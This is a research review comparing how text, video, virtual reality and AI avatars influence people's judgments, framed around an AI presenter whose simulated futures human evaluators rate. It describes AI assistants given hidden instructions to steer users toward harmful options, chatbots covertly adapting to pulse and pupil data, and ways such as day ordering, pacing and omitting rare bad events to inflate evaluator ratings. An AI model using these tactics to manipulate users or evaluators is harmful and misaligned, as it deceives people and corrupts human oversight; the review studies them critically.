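These experiments also had no text condition. An honest text could have said simply that each square pays on 25 of 100 choices, and anyone who believed it would have had little reason to favour the target. But a fair test of whether text is safer would compare the optimised experience with an optimised text, which none of the researchers wrote. The results show that a program can steer people through what they experience, but not whether it is harder to steer them through text.

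### Reading the odds and sampling the outcomes

Another line of research does compare text with experience, but nobody tries to influence participants' choices. In a typical experiment, one group reads the odds of two gambles. The other group draws as many unpaid sample outcomes from each gamble as they like, then makes one choice that counts.

In an early experiment, people chose between $3 for certain and a gamble, after either reading the odds or learning from samples of the outcomes. When the gamble was an 80% chance of $4, 36% of those who read the odds took it, compared with 88% of those who sampled. When it was a 10% chance of $32, the difference reversed, with 48% of readers and 20% of samplers taking it. Both gambles are worth $3.20 on average. The rare outcome was getting nothing in the first gamble and winning the prize in the second, and both times it seems to have mattered less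 to the people who sampled.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined data from more than 6,000 participants and 70,000 choices. Choices made after reading about the options differed from those made after sampling them by an average of 9.7 percentage points in the expected direction, or 13.4 on a different measure.

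Much of this gap comes from small samples. Participants usually stopped after about 20 draws, and in 36% of cases they had missed at least one possible outcome, as the earlier arithmetic with random days would predict. But a gap remained when Wulff and colleagues looked only at cases in which the sampled frequencies were close to the true odds. People seem to treat a rare outcome differently after sampling, even when they have seen it about as often as its true odds predict.

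Small samples also exaggerate differences. People who sampled the two options saw about twice as large a gap between them as people who read the odds. An evaluator who spends a few days in each of two simulated futures may therefore form a stronger preference than the futures justify, even if the presenter has done nothing wrong.

People also tended to choose the option with the better average in their sample. They did so in 66% of choices when they had seen every possible outcome, and in 89% when they had missed one. The difference arises partly because an incomplete sample often makes the choice look easy, for instance when a gamble has so far paid nothing. This is a problem for evaluators, because people follow their samples most consistently when those samples are incomplete.

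Because of this gap, leaving out rare bad events should produce a larger presentation gain in text than in a simulation, making the format difference negative for this one trick. Suppose that a future contains a few terrible days. Evaluators who read an honest text that states the odds will tend to give those days more weight than they deserve, while those who go through an honest simulation will tend to give them too little. If the presenter leaves the days out, both groups get the same rosy picture, but the readers' ratings rise more because they started lower.

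The gap was about 20 points when one option was risky and the other was certain, but it nearly vanished on the first measure when both were risky. Two possible futures are both risky, so the effect may be small when an evaluator compares them. It could be larger when she compares a proposed future with a present she regards as certain.

### When simulated experience helps

Experience can also correct errors that text produces. Hogarth and Soyer (2011), in *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, asked when experience leads to better probability judgments than a description does. People of differing statistical ability answered seven well-known probability problems with and without the chance to watch simulated outcomes arrive one at a time. In a further experiment, participants interpreted the results of a regression, a statistical estimate of how one quantity varies with another. Simulated experience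 improved participants' judgments, and even people with little grasp of statistics reached accurate answers.

If a disease affects one person in 100, and a test catches every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people, then someone who tests positive has about a one in six chance of being ill. People who read this problem often conclude that such a person is very probably ill. Someone who watches simulated patients instead doesn't need to know the formula, because among those who test positive she will see about five healthy people for each one who is ill.

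The best case for experiential feedback is that many facts about a future are statistical, and an evaluator may misunderstand a correct sentence about them. If a policy will halve a rare risk and slightly raise a common one, an evaluator could well understand its effects more accurately by watching a few hundred simulated lives pass quickly than by studying the percentages.

The benefit depends on what Hogarth and Soyer's subtitle calls "kind" experience, meaning samples that are a reliable guide to what is being judged. Their simulations drew outcomes from the correct probabilities and were not designed to favor any answer. In the two-option game, the program chose outcomes for their effect on the player, and the same readiness to learn from experience misled people. Whether a simulation informs people better than a text therefore depends heavily on who selects the outcomes they see.

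The effect also depends on speed. The simulations that helped people reason about probability were fast and showed little detail, almost the opposite of a vivid simulation of an afternoon in someone's life.

### Peaks, endings and length

A presenter who isn't allowed to omit or invent days can still choose which day comes last and how long each one lasts. According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its final moment. Its length has little influence, a finding called duration neglect.

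In the best-known demonstration, *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 students held one hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the temperature rose by about a degree. Those last 30 seconds were still unpleasant, but less so for most of the students. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and added more.

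The milder ending seems to be why most students chose the longer trial. Among the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell in the last half-minute, 17 chose the longer trial, while the other 11 split almost evenly. Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer but gave its length little weight when choosing.

Kahneman and colleagues describe similar results from less artificial settings. In one study, people watched short, plotless films, ranging from penguins at play to an amputation. Each film had two versions, one three times as long as the other. Viewers' overall ratings followed the peak and the end of their moment-by-moment ratings, and length made no further difference. In another study, patients rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but duration had no significant effect on how bad patients later said the procedure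 had been.

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, pooled 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end score and people's overall evaluations. The effect of duration was close to zero. The plain average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well, so the finding doesn't mean that people ignore everything between the peak and the end. In ordinary life the average and the peak-end score mostly rise and fall together, since a holiday with a wonderful best day and a good last day was probably good on the whole.

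A presenter can deliberately make the two measures diverge. For example, a presenter could show an evaluator two futures, each consisting of five days. The evaluator would rate each day out of ten if she judged it alone. The peak-end score is the average of the ratings for the best day and the last day.

| Days, in the order shown | Mean | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 3, 3, 3, 8 | 5.2 | 8.5 |
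| 7, 7, 7, 7, 6 | 6.8 | 6.5 |

The second future is better by 1.6 points on average, but the first is 2 points ahead on the peak-end score. An evaluator can prefer the worse future even if she only partly follows the peak-end rule. If her verdict is a weighted average of the two scores, this happens once the peak-end score gets more than about 44% of the weight.

Order alone can change a future's peak-end score considerably. The first future scores 6 when its days are shown as 9, 8, 3, 3, 3, and 9 when they are shown as 8, 3, 3, 3, 9. A random order would give 7.1 on average. For an evaluator who relied entirely on peak and end, the best order would produce a presentation gain of 1.9 points, even if the simulation showed every day accurately.

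A random order would remove the presenter's advantage but not the evaluator's own error. The second future averages 6.9 under a random order, slightly below the first future's 7.1, because shuffling does not change the height of the peak.

Duration neglect may distort judgments when a simulation compresses time. If a future contains one wonderful summer and six dull years, a simulation might spend ten minutes on each. Visitors who are told the true lengths may still fail to take them into account, as the students did even though they knew which trial was longer. However, Kahneman and colleagues expected length to matter when an episode was far longer or shorter than people had anticipated. The evidence also comes from experiences that lasted minutes or hours, and nobody has shown that the effect extends to simulated years.

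People may make these errors even when they don't have the experience themselves. In a study by Varey and Kahneman that Kahneman and colleagues summarise, participants only saw lists of numbers, supposedly another person's ratings of discomfort at five-minute intervals. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it added five more minutes of discomfort. The peak and the end accounted for 94% of the variation in their judgments, and duration added only 3%. A text that describes a future day by day could lead readers to make the same mistake. Stating the average instead would avoid this, but a visit has no equally natural way to do so.

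### Playback speed

A presenter can also change how fast an event unfolds. In *Slow motion increases perceived intent*, Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016) found that people who watched a harmful act in slow motion judged it more deliberate than people who watched the same footage at normal speed. When viewers saw both versions, the difference shrank but did not disappear.

Both groups watched the same recorded event, so either version would have passed a check for invented or missing scenes. An evaluator might well care about intent, for instance when a simulated police officer uses force. Replaying that scene at normal speed would help, but a whole simulated future can't be replayed that way. A simulation that covers ten years in an hour has to compress almost everything, and somebody has to decide which parts to show more slowly.

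## Experiments comparing text with video, virtual reality and AI avatars

An experiment without a text condition can't show that simulations are more open to manipulation than text. Text is also a strong baseline, because chat assistants can already change people's minds a good deal with text alone.

### How far text already moves people

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people everyday problems such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI assistant for at least ten turns, then rated them again. One group had a neutral assistant with instructions to serve the user's interests. A second group had an assistant with hidden instructions to promote a particular harmful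 option. A third group had the same manipulative assistant, plus a list of psychological tactics for it to use.

For purchases, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 28.3% with the neutral one. For emotional problems, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. (The abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% for purchases, but the reported effect size fits 61.4% and 28.3%.) Both differences have a Cohen's h of 0.68, which measures the gap between two percentages on a scale roughly comparable with standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The list of tactics made no clear difference to how often people switched.

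Few participants seemed to notice the manipulation. Among those who had the manipulative assistant for purchases, 87% found it helpful, and only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in their comments. Among those who had it for emotional problems, 8% mentioned such signs.

This comes fairly close to measuring a presentation gain in text, because the options were identical and only the discussion of them differed. But the neutral assistant was trying to help, rather than following a rule that ignores ratings. On purchases, people switched to the best option in 31.7% of cases with the neutral assistant and 5.3% with the manipulative one. Some of that gap may therefore come from the neutral assistant's good advice as well as the other's manipulation. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody lost money by following bad advice.

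Text-based AI also outperforms skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 typed conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a human or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes. In the first two experiments, AI raised agreement by about 14 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, and ordinary people recruited online raised it by 4.7.

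In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with AI or with a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters with eight hours of coaching. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims correlated strongly with persuasiveness (R² = 0.89). False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones,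 and participants could barely tell which persuaders made things up. Because the limits changed length, speed and the number of claims together, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the claims.

If the amount of text is what persuades people, a speaking character is at some disadvantage. Six replies of 294 words come to about 1,760 words, which most adults can read in seven or eight minutes. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, they would take nearly 12 minutes, leaving the visitor about two minutes to talk in a 14-minute conversation. A simulation's visuals might make up for this, but these experiments used only text. Hackenburg and colleagues note that rapport and a speaker's standing may matter more in spoken or face-to-face conversation. They also cite recent large studies in which video added little to political messages and skilled listening didn't make video conversations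 more persuasive.

Five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A rating collected right after a presentation is therefore likely to reflect the presentation's influence near its peak. Delaying the rating could reduce that influence, but evaluators would also forget some of what they had learned.

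### The same message on video and in writing

To isolate the effect of format, an experiment has to keep the content the same. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) did this in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, using 72 short clips and 7,609 Americans. Two thirds of the clips were professional political advertisements, and the rest were popular YouTube videos about Covid-19. For each message, the researchers randomly assigned participants to watch the clip, read a transcript that also described the important visuals, or receive nothing.

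Video increased people's belief that the events had really happened by 0.26 standard deviations for the advertisements and 0.28 for the Covid clips. It changed their attitudes much less, shifting them towards the message by 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations more than the transcript did. The transcript itself had shifted them by 0.07 and 0.14 compared with no message. Adding sound and pictures therefore roughly doubled the small effect of the words.

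The larger effect on belief could still matter for simulations. Wittenberg and colleagues asked participants whether a depicted event had taken place, for example whether a senator had made a certain statement. An evaluator of a simulated future instead has to judge how likely the scene is, and seeing it might make it feel more likely, though the experiment didn't test this.

Wittenberg and colleagues think they may have overestimated video's advantage, because an annotated transcript is awkward to read. An opinion piece based on the same material might do better, and an AI system rewarded for approval would be free to write one.

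The results were also consistent across clips. The largest advantage that video had over text in changing attitudes, on any clip, was smaller than its smallest advantage on belief. Because the advertisements were professionally made, this is evidence against the idea that video has a special persuasive power that any competent producer can use. It is weaker evidence about a system that can make a thousand versions of one scene and learn from viewers' reactions to each.

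Results from health research are more mixed. *Comparing a Video and Text Version of a Web-Based Computer-Tailored Intervention* reports a trial of an obesity-prevention programme for Dutch adults. Compared with a control group, people who received either version consumed less energy, but only those who received the video version had a lower body mass index. Participants also liked the video version more. However, *Examining the Persuasive Effects of Health Communication in Short Videos*, a systematic review, cites earlier findings that video had smaller effects than either text or video games. One suggested reason is that readers have to imagine the scene, which takes more mental effort than watching it. An immersive simulation is more like a game than a short clip, so evidence from passive video may understate its effect.

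### Moral judgments in virtual reality

Virtual reality may change what people pay attention to, as well as how strongly they react. *Moral and Affective Film Set (MAAFS)*, which presents films for research on moral judgment, cites a study of trolley dilemmas, in which people must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Participants responded differently in virtual reality than when they read the same dilemma as text.

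Text leaves readers to fill in the details, which may make the events seem more abstract. Other research cited there found that people who think abstractly pay more attention to ends than to means and make less harsh moral judgments. Suppose a city clears three districts to build a flood barrier that later saves thousands of lives. On this account, a reader would give more weight to the lives saved and less to the evictions than someone who stands in a simulated flat during one, though neither reaction is obviously correct.

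A presenter could exploit this difference by describing the evictions in a written summary and then simulating the dry streets. Both parts could be accurate. This is speculative, since the trolley experiment involved a single decision and not a judgment of a whole society. But comparing an all-text presentation with an all-simulation one could miss this kind of manipulation.

### A video of advanced dementia

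Doctors sometimes ask older people which treatment they would want if they developed advanced dementia, which many of them have never seen. In *Video decision support tool for advance care planning in dementia*, Volandes, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues (2009) tested whether seeing it would change their answers. They recruited 200 people aged 65 or over through four primary care clinics in Boston. Everyone heard a description of the disease, and 94 also watched a video of a patient with it.

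Volandes and colleagues found that the people who saw the video were more likely to choose comfort as the goal of their care. They also knew more about the disease, and their preferences were more stable over the following six weeks.

These results suggest that the video informed people. If it had only upset them, they would have been less likely to score higher on knowledge, and many might have changed their minds once the feeling passed. But neither result rules out bias. Someone can learn from a video that patients with advanced dementia cannot walk and still overestimate how much they suffer. A vivid image can also stay in memory for six weeks whether or not it is representative, so people's choices could remain stable because of a lasting bias.

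The viewers also saw the patient from the outside, so they could report how they felt about watching her without knowing how she felt. An immersive simulation could show the scene from the patient's position, but its designers would have to guess what the experience is like, and viewers couldn't check the guess.

What a video includes also matters. *Digital Decision Aids to Support Decision-Making in Palliative and End-of-Life Dementia Care*, a systematic review, reports that such videos cover the main features of the disease, which is incurable and leaves patients unable to communicate, walk or feed themselves. These facts are accurate and central to the decision. A clip of the same patient enjoying a song might also be accurate, and could lead some viewers to choose differently.

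Further experiments could better separate the two explanations. Researchers could show different groups different but equally typical patients, or the same patient on different days. If people's choices depended heavily on which clip they saw, the selection of the clip would explain much of the video's effect. Researchers could also compare viewers with people who had cared for a relative with advanced dementia. If the video moved viewers' choices towards those of the carers, that would be evidence that it had informed them. On current evidence, the video probably informed people more than it biased them, since it filled a gap in their knowledge and covered facts that matter to the choice.

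A trial with heart-failure patients found a large effect in the same direction. According to *Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions*, a systematic review, El-Jawahri and colleagues gave 246 hospitalised patients either a spoken description of the goals of care or the same description with a six-minute video and a checklist. In the video group, 68% said they would forgo cardiopulmonary resuscitation, against 35% of the others (Cohen's h = 0.67). The video group also scored higher on knowledge (4.1 against 3.0).

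This is much larger than the 0.1 standard deviations by which political video outperformed its transcript, probably because the medical trials did not keep the content the same. Both groups heard the description, but one also received additional material. The heart-failure trial added a checklist as well as a video, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the video. People who watched the political videos or read the transcripts received nearly identical information, often on issues they already had opinions about.

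### Conversations with a future self

Two studies from the MIT Media Lab come closer than any of these videos to letting people experience a future. In both, participants uploaded a portrait and answered questions about their lives and hopes. The system then created a version of each participant 30 years older, who talked about how life had turned out. Claude, Anthropic's large language model, generated the older self's memories and replies.

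Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, recruited 192 people aged 18 to 28 who were undecided about an important choice. Each participant named two options, such as law school and medical school, and said which one they were leaning towards. A control group thought the decision over in their usual way. The others spoke for at least seven minutes with one or more simulated older versions of themselves, each with an aged, animated face and a copy of the participant's voice.

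One group met only the self who had chosen A, another met only the self who had chosen B, and a third met both. A fourth group met both plus a self who had chosen option C, which the system invented from the participant's answers. For example, someone torn between becoming a doctor and an engineer might also meet a professor of bioengineering.

The researchers designed the system to describe only positive outcomes for these lives, to help participants picture the best realistic version of each path. But a participant who met only the A self heard a flattering account of one future, in her own voice, and nothing about the other.

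| Older selves met | Switched to | Share who switched | Control group | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | A | 18.4% (7 of 38) | 8.1% (3 of 37) | 0.068 |
| B only | B | 15.4% (6 of 39) | 5.3% or 2.7% | 0.054 |
| A and B | A or B | 34.2% (13 of 38) | 10.8% (4 of 37) | 0.015 |
| A, B and C | C | 20.0% (8 of 40) | 2.7% (1 of 37) | 0.019 |

(The headcounts come from the percentages and group sizes.)

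In their abstract, Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the effects of the one-sided avatars significant, but neither result reaches the usual threshold of p < 0.05. They also give two different control rates for option B. The higher one, 5.3%, can't be right for a group of 37, because one person is 2.7% of the group and two are 5.4%. The lower one also fits the overall control rate of 10.8%.

The result for option A may be weaker still. A one-sided Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups like these, reproduces the reported p-values in the last two rows of the table, but it gives about 0.17 for the first row instead of the reported 0.068. The researchers may have used a different denominator for that row, for instance by leaving out people who couldn't switch to A because they already preferred it.

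Even if both one-sided effects are real, they may not show that the avatars steered people in a particular direction. When participants met both selves, about 21% switched to A and 13% to B. These figures are close to the 18% who switched after meeting only the A self and the 15% who switched after meeting only the B self. If one-sided flattery moved people towards A, also hearing from an equally happy B self should have weakened the effect. With fewer than 40 people in each group, the study could easily have missed such a difference. But the results also fit the simpler explanation that talking through a decision with an older self makes people reconsider it, whichever way they were leaning.

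Option C had a clearer effect, with eight of 40 people adopting a plan that the system had suggested minutes earlier. But nobody suggested a third option to the control group, so a typed question such as "Have you thought about teaching bioengineering?" might have worked equally well. The result still indicates that some people will quickly adopt a proposal built from their own stated values, which is relevant to a system that can propose futures as well as present them.

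The study had no text condition, and the control group had no conversation. The avatar's face and voice, the conversation itself and the extra time spent on the decision may each have contributed to the effect. Participants rated the avatars' reasoning about how life had turned out more highly than their visual realism or emotional appeal. This points to the conversation as the cause, although people are often wrong about what influenced them.

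In *Future You*, Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025) assigned 92 people to four groups of 23. Three groups talked with their older self, one by text, one by voice and one through an animated avatar. The fourth talked with a chatbot that had a neutral voice and was not an older self. The main outcome was future self-continuity, the sense of connection between one's present and future self. The researchers also measured mood, hope and opinions of the conversation, but not decisions.

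All three kinds of older self increased future self-continuity compared with the control, by 0.76 points for voice, 0.74 for the avatar and 0.60 for text. The avatar increased the vividness of participants' picture of their future self the most, by 1.08 points, compared with 0.88 for voice and 0.86 for text. None of the differences between the three formats was significant. The four groups also did not differ significantly in how persuasive they rated the conversation (p = 0.199), and text received the highest average rating for realism.

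Albrecht and colleagues conclude that how compelling a conversation feels matters far more than its format. The study is too small to support such a strong conclusion. With 23 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, though adjusting for people's starting scores would let it detect somewhat smaller ones. Detecting an advantage as small as that of political video would take about 1,600 people in each group. The researchers acknowledge that the study may have missed subtler differences between formats.

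The avatar's gain in vividness was 0.22 points larger than that of text. If that comparison is about as precise as the comparisons with the control group, the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.7. At the upper end, the avatar's gain would be nearly double that of text. The text group also saw a picture of their aged face throughout the chat, so the study compared a still portrait and typing with a moving portrait and speech.

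The researchers also argue that the quality of the language model matters more than the format. But they tested the models by having them talk with five simulated participants, then using another language model to score the conversations. These scores can't be compared directly with the results from real people.

The format may have influenced what people talked about. In the text group, 52.6% of messages concerned careers, business and advice, and 18.7% were broader reflections on life and the future. With the avatar, 31.1% were broader reflections. With only 23 people in a group, a few talkative participants could have produced much of this difference. If larger studies find the same pattern, evaluators may ask about different parts of a future when they visit it than when they read about it, and a presenter would have different weaknesses to hide in each format.

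### Average effects and optimised presentations

The table below puts some of these results on a roughly common scale. Effects on attitudes are in standard deviations, and effects on choices are in Cohen's h. The figure for Hackenburg and colleagues assumes a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points on their 100-point scale.

| Comparison | Outcome | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative and neutral text assistants (Sabour and colleagues) | Switching to a harmful option | 0.64–0.68 |
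| Persuasive AI and a neutral chat, both in text (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Attitude to a policy | 0.5 |
| Transcript and no message (Wittenberg and colleagues) | Attitude to the message's claim | 0.07–0.14 |
| Video and transcript (Wittenberg and colleagues) | Attitude to the message's claim | 0.08–0.11 |
| Two avatars and thinking alone (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | Switching to the other option | 0.58 |

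The larger effects come from comparisons in which only one group had a persuasive conversation or extra content. Only the comparison in the fourth row changes the format while keeping the content nearly the same, and its effect is about 0.1.

Even that result does not measure the format difference, in which any advantage that all videos share over all texts cancels out.

Suppose that an average video is 0.1 standard deviations more persuasive than an average text, and that a system keeps the best of 100 versions in each format. If the effects of different texts have a spread of 0.2 and those of different videos a spread of 0.1, text gains about 0.5 and video about 0.25, so the best text is more persuasive than the best video. If the spreads are swapped, video gains 0.5 and text 0.25. An experiment that compared only average texts and videos would find the same 0.1 difference in both cases.

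None of these studies measured those spreads directly. Wittenberg and colleagues used 72 messages, but each covered a different topic and had only one video version. Albrecht and colleagues found that participants who rated the conversation as more persuasive also gained more in future self-continuity (a correlation of 0.39). This might mean that some conversations worked much better than others within the same format. It might also mean that some people are easier to influence, or that people who felt influenced rated the conversation higher afterwards.

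Sabour and colleagues' experiment comes closest to supplying half of the necessary comparison, because it compares a text assistant that has a hidden aim with one that doesn't. An equivalent experiment with speaking characters in a simulation could supply the other half. But the text assistant was only following instructions and hadn't been trained on which replies changed people's choices. Similarly, the older selves in the MIT studies described happy lives because the researchers designed them to, not because a system had learned from earlier participants which happy lives and tones of voice were most likely to change someone's mind.

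## Experiments on presentations that respond to the viewer

The simulated older selves in the MIT studies responded to what people said to them. A headset can also detect reactions that people don't put into words, and a generator could use those reactions to change the scene while the evaluator is still in it. A printed description can't adapt this way, so if live adaptation raises ratings by much, that would be a reason to expect higher ratings for immersive simulations than for printed descriptions.

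### Sensing and adjusting

The system shows the evaluator something, records her reaction, infers what she thinks or feels, and adjusts what comes next. It repeats these steps throughout the visit. Suppose her gaze rests on a boarded-up shop in a simulated town. The system might infer that she is worried about local businesses and put a busy market around the next corner. If she then seems to relax, it can show her more busy streets.

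Headsets need some of these signals to work. They have to track the wearer's head, for example, to draw the scene from the right angle. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes two consumer headsets, the Apple Vision Pro and the Meta Quest 3. Both map the room with cameras and depth sensors and follow the wearer's movements, and the Quest 3 also tracks hands. Smart glasses with cameras and microphones can pass what the wearer sees and hears to an AI model. Pulse sensors are less common, but Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, used the HP Reverb G2 Omnicept, which has one. It reports heart rate once a second and pupil diameter 120 times a second.

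These readings could help with training as well as live adjustment. An hour-long visit produces one rating but 3,600 heart-rate readings and 432,000 pupil readings for each eye. If some pattern in these readings predicts the rating, developers could estimate which minutes of the visit raised the rating. In the earlier model, the gain from choosing among several versions is proportional to the correlation between the system's predictions and the true effects. Sensors that raised this correlation from 0.3 to 0.4 would increase the gain by a third, but nobody has measured how much sensors would raise it.

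### Rosenberg's argument

Rosenberg, who built an early augmented-reality system at a US Air Force laboratory in 1992, thinks this loop could make AI unusually manipulative. Salespeople already watch a customer's face and adjust their pitch, which tends to work better than handing over a brochure. An AI system could do the same with more data, more arguments, and a record of how each person had reacted before. It could also change its face and voice, or the lighting in the room. The customer would learn nothing from its expressions, because the system would have chosen them for their effect.

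In his main example, a man sits in a coffeehouse wearing augmented-reality glasses, which add generated objects to his view of the real room. While he is looking away, the system adds a couple at the next table, who start chatting about a car they have just bought. He thinks he is overhearing strangers, but the system is adjusting their conversation in response to his face and pupils. If he pays more attention when they mention the engine, they go on to talk about performance, and if he loses interest in the sound system, they drop it.

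Rosenberg compares the system to a thermostat, which strengthens his argument. A thermostat works without a theory of how houses lose heat, or even a very good thermometer, because it keeps correcting its errors. A persuasive system might likewise work with only crude readings of a person and no real understanding of them. Rosenberg wants regulators to ban such real-time loops when AI agents use them to increase their influence.

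The sensors exist, and experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show that AI can be very persuasive in conversation. But Rosenberg presents no experiments of his own, and his argument depends on how much the feedback loop adds to a system that is already persuasive. His claim that it could become "the most effective form of targeted manipulation ever developed" is extrapolation, as is his example of a couple whom nobody recognises as generated. An evaluator in a simulation would already know that everyone around her is generated, so only his argument about the loop applies to her.

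The thermostat comparison also has a weakness, because a thermometer measures the temperature that the thermostat controls, but pupil size doesn't measure approval. An evaluator's pupils may widen because she likes the market, because she suspects that someone put it there to please her, or because the street got darker. She gives her rating only at the end of the visit, so the system would have to learn from earlier visits which reactions predict a high rating.

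### A chatbot with access to pulse and pupils

Wei and colleagues tested part of this loop with 24 people aged 18 to 40. Each had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with a chatbot, GPT-4 Turbo, in a plain virtual room. The chatbot argued against the participant's opinions on topics such as education and the cost of living.

In two of the conversations, the chatbot received data on how much the participant's heart rate and pupil size had varied during the latest turn, along with resting averages. Its instructions were to infer the participant's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. In the other two, it had neither the data nor these instructions. Participants wore the same headset throughout and learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

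| Outcome | Sensing off | Sensing on |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness rating before disclosure (1 to 7) | 2.33 | 3.75 |
| Opinion moved towards the chatbot's position | 12 of 46 conversations | 25 of 47 conversations |
| Opinion moved away from it | 6 of 46 | 6 of 47 |
| Replies containing a question mark | 91.9% | 67.9% |

Persuasiveness ratings differed by 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Even with sensing on, the average rating was below the middle of the scale. Opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position, but the interval runs from 0.06 to 1.07, so the true effect could be very small.

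After participants learned about the sensing, they rated the chatbot as less persuasive, and the advantage of sensing fell to 0.33 points, which was not significant. There was no clear sign that the effect of sensing on opinions had changed. If larger studies find the same pattern, telling evaluators about the sensing might make them more critical of the presenter without making them harder to influence. But disclosure always came halfway through, so its effect can't be separated from that of the two earlier conversations.

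It is also unclear how many people noticed the adaptation. Wei and colleagues asked about it in interviews after all four conversations but reported only individual comments. One participant, who by then knew about the sensing, said of the signal, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

The biggest problem is that the experiment always gave the chatbot the data and the instructions to adapt together. In a preliminary test that separated them, judges saw adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of cases when the chatbot had both, 15.1% when it had only the instructions, and 2.8% when it had only the data. The chatbot therefore needed data to respond to, but the data may not have had to be accurate. Giving it another participant's readings would help to test this. If it were just as persuasive with those, the effect would come from its change of style, which a text chatbot could copy. The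 drop in questions suggests that the chatbot had become more assertive.

Nothing in the virtual room changed in response to the participant, so the experiment tested sensing and conversation but not an adaptive scene. It had no text condition either.

### How much adaptation adds

Research on personalised text gives some reason to doubt that adapting to the viewer adds much. Wei and colleagues cite two large studies in which tailoring messages to the recipient added little to a good general message. But in another study they cite, GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had basic information about its opponent. Physiological adaptation is somewhat different because it can respond to changes in one person during a conversation as well as to differences between people. In the reward-scheduling experiments, adapting to behaviour alone beat the best fixed schedule, but only by a few percentage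 points.

The sensors are noisy. Wei and colleagues say that one heart-rate reading a second gives only rough context, and they don't treat their measurements as direct readings of emotion. They also used a plain room, but every change of light in a detailed simulation would affect the pupils.

Text chat also adapts to the evaluator, often using better information than sensors provide. An evaluator who types "but where do the old people live?" reveals much more about her doubts than her pulse would. Sensors would probably add most when she is silent, as she might be while walking through a simulated town. They may therefore mainly replace what people reveal by typing in a chat, although a visitor who talks to the characters would supply both words and sensor readings.

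### Images altered to change what people see

A generator could also influence the evaluator through small changes to the picture itself. Researchers first studied such changes in image-recognition networks, which can mislabel a photograph after tiny alterations to its pixels. They call the altered pictures adversarial images.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures, some of which had been altered to fool neural networks. Participants saw each picture for about 0.07 seconds, then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes on the altered pictures. However, typical images from the experiment didn't fool people who could look for as long as they liked.

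In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. In three experiments with almost 400 people each, participants compared two nearly identical versions of a picture and chose, for example, the more cat-like one. They chose the version that the networks predicted about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With the smallest alteration, which changed each pixel by at most two levels on a 255-level scale, people in one experiment chose the predicted version 52% of the time, while a network not used to design the images chose it 85.3% of the time. People made few mistakes when asked to identify what a single altered picture showed.

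Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects. They altered pictures using neural networks trained to resist ordinary adversarial images. People saw each picture for 0.2 seconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. With the strongest alterations, about 90% of answers did not match the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

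At that strength, people may not be making a mistake. If most viewers see a cat where there used to be a dog, perhaps the picture now shows a cat. This could still matter to an auditor, because a check that measures how much the pixels have changed might pass a scene that now looks quite different to people.

There is also evidence that such effects depend on how the experiment is designed. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and networks fell to near chance once the researchers controlled the choice of images and the answers on offer. In a later study, Veerabadran and colleagues addressed part of this problem by asking different questions about the same pair of images, and people's choices changed with the question. The effect therefore looks real, but it is small.

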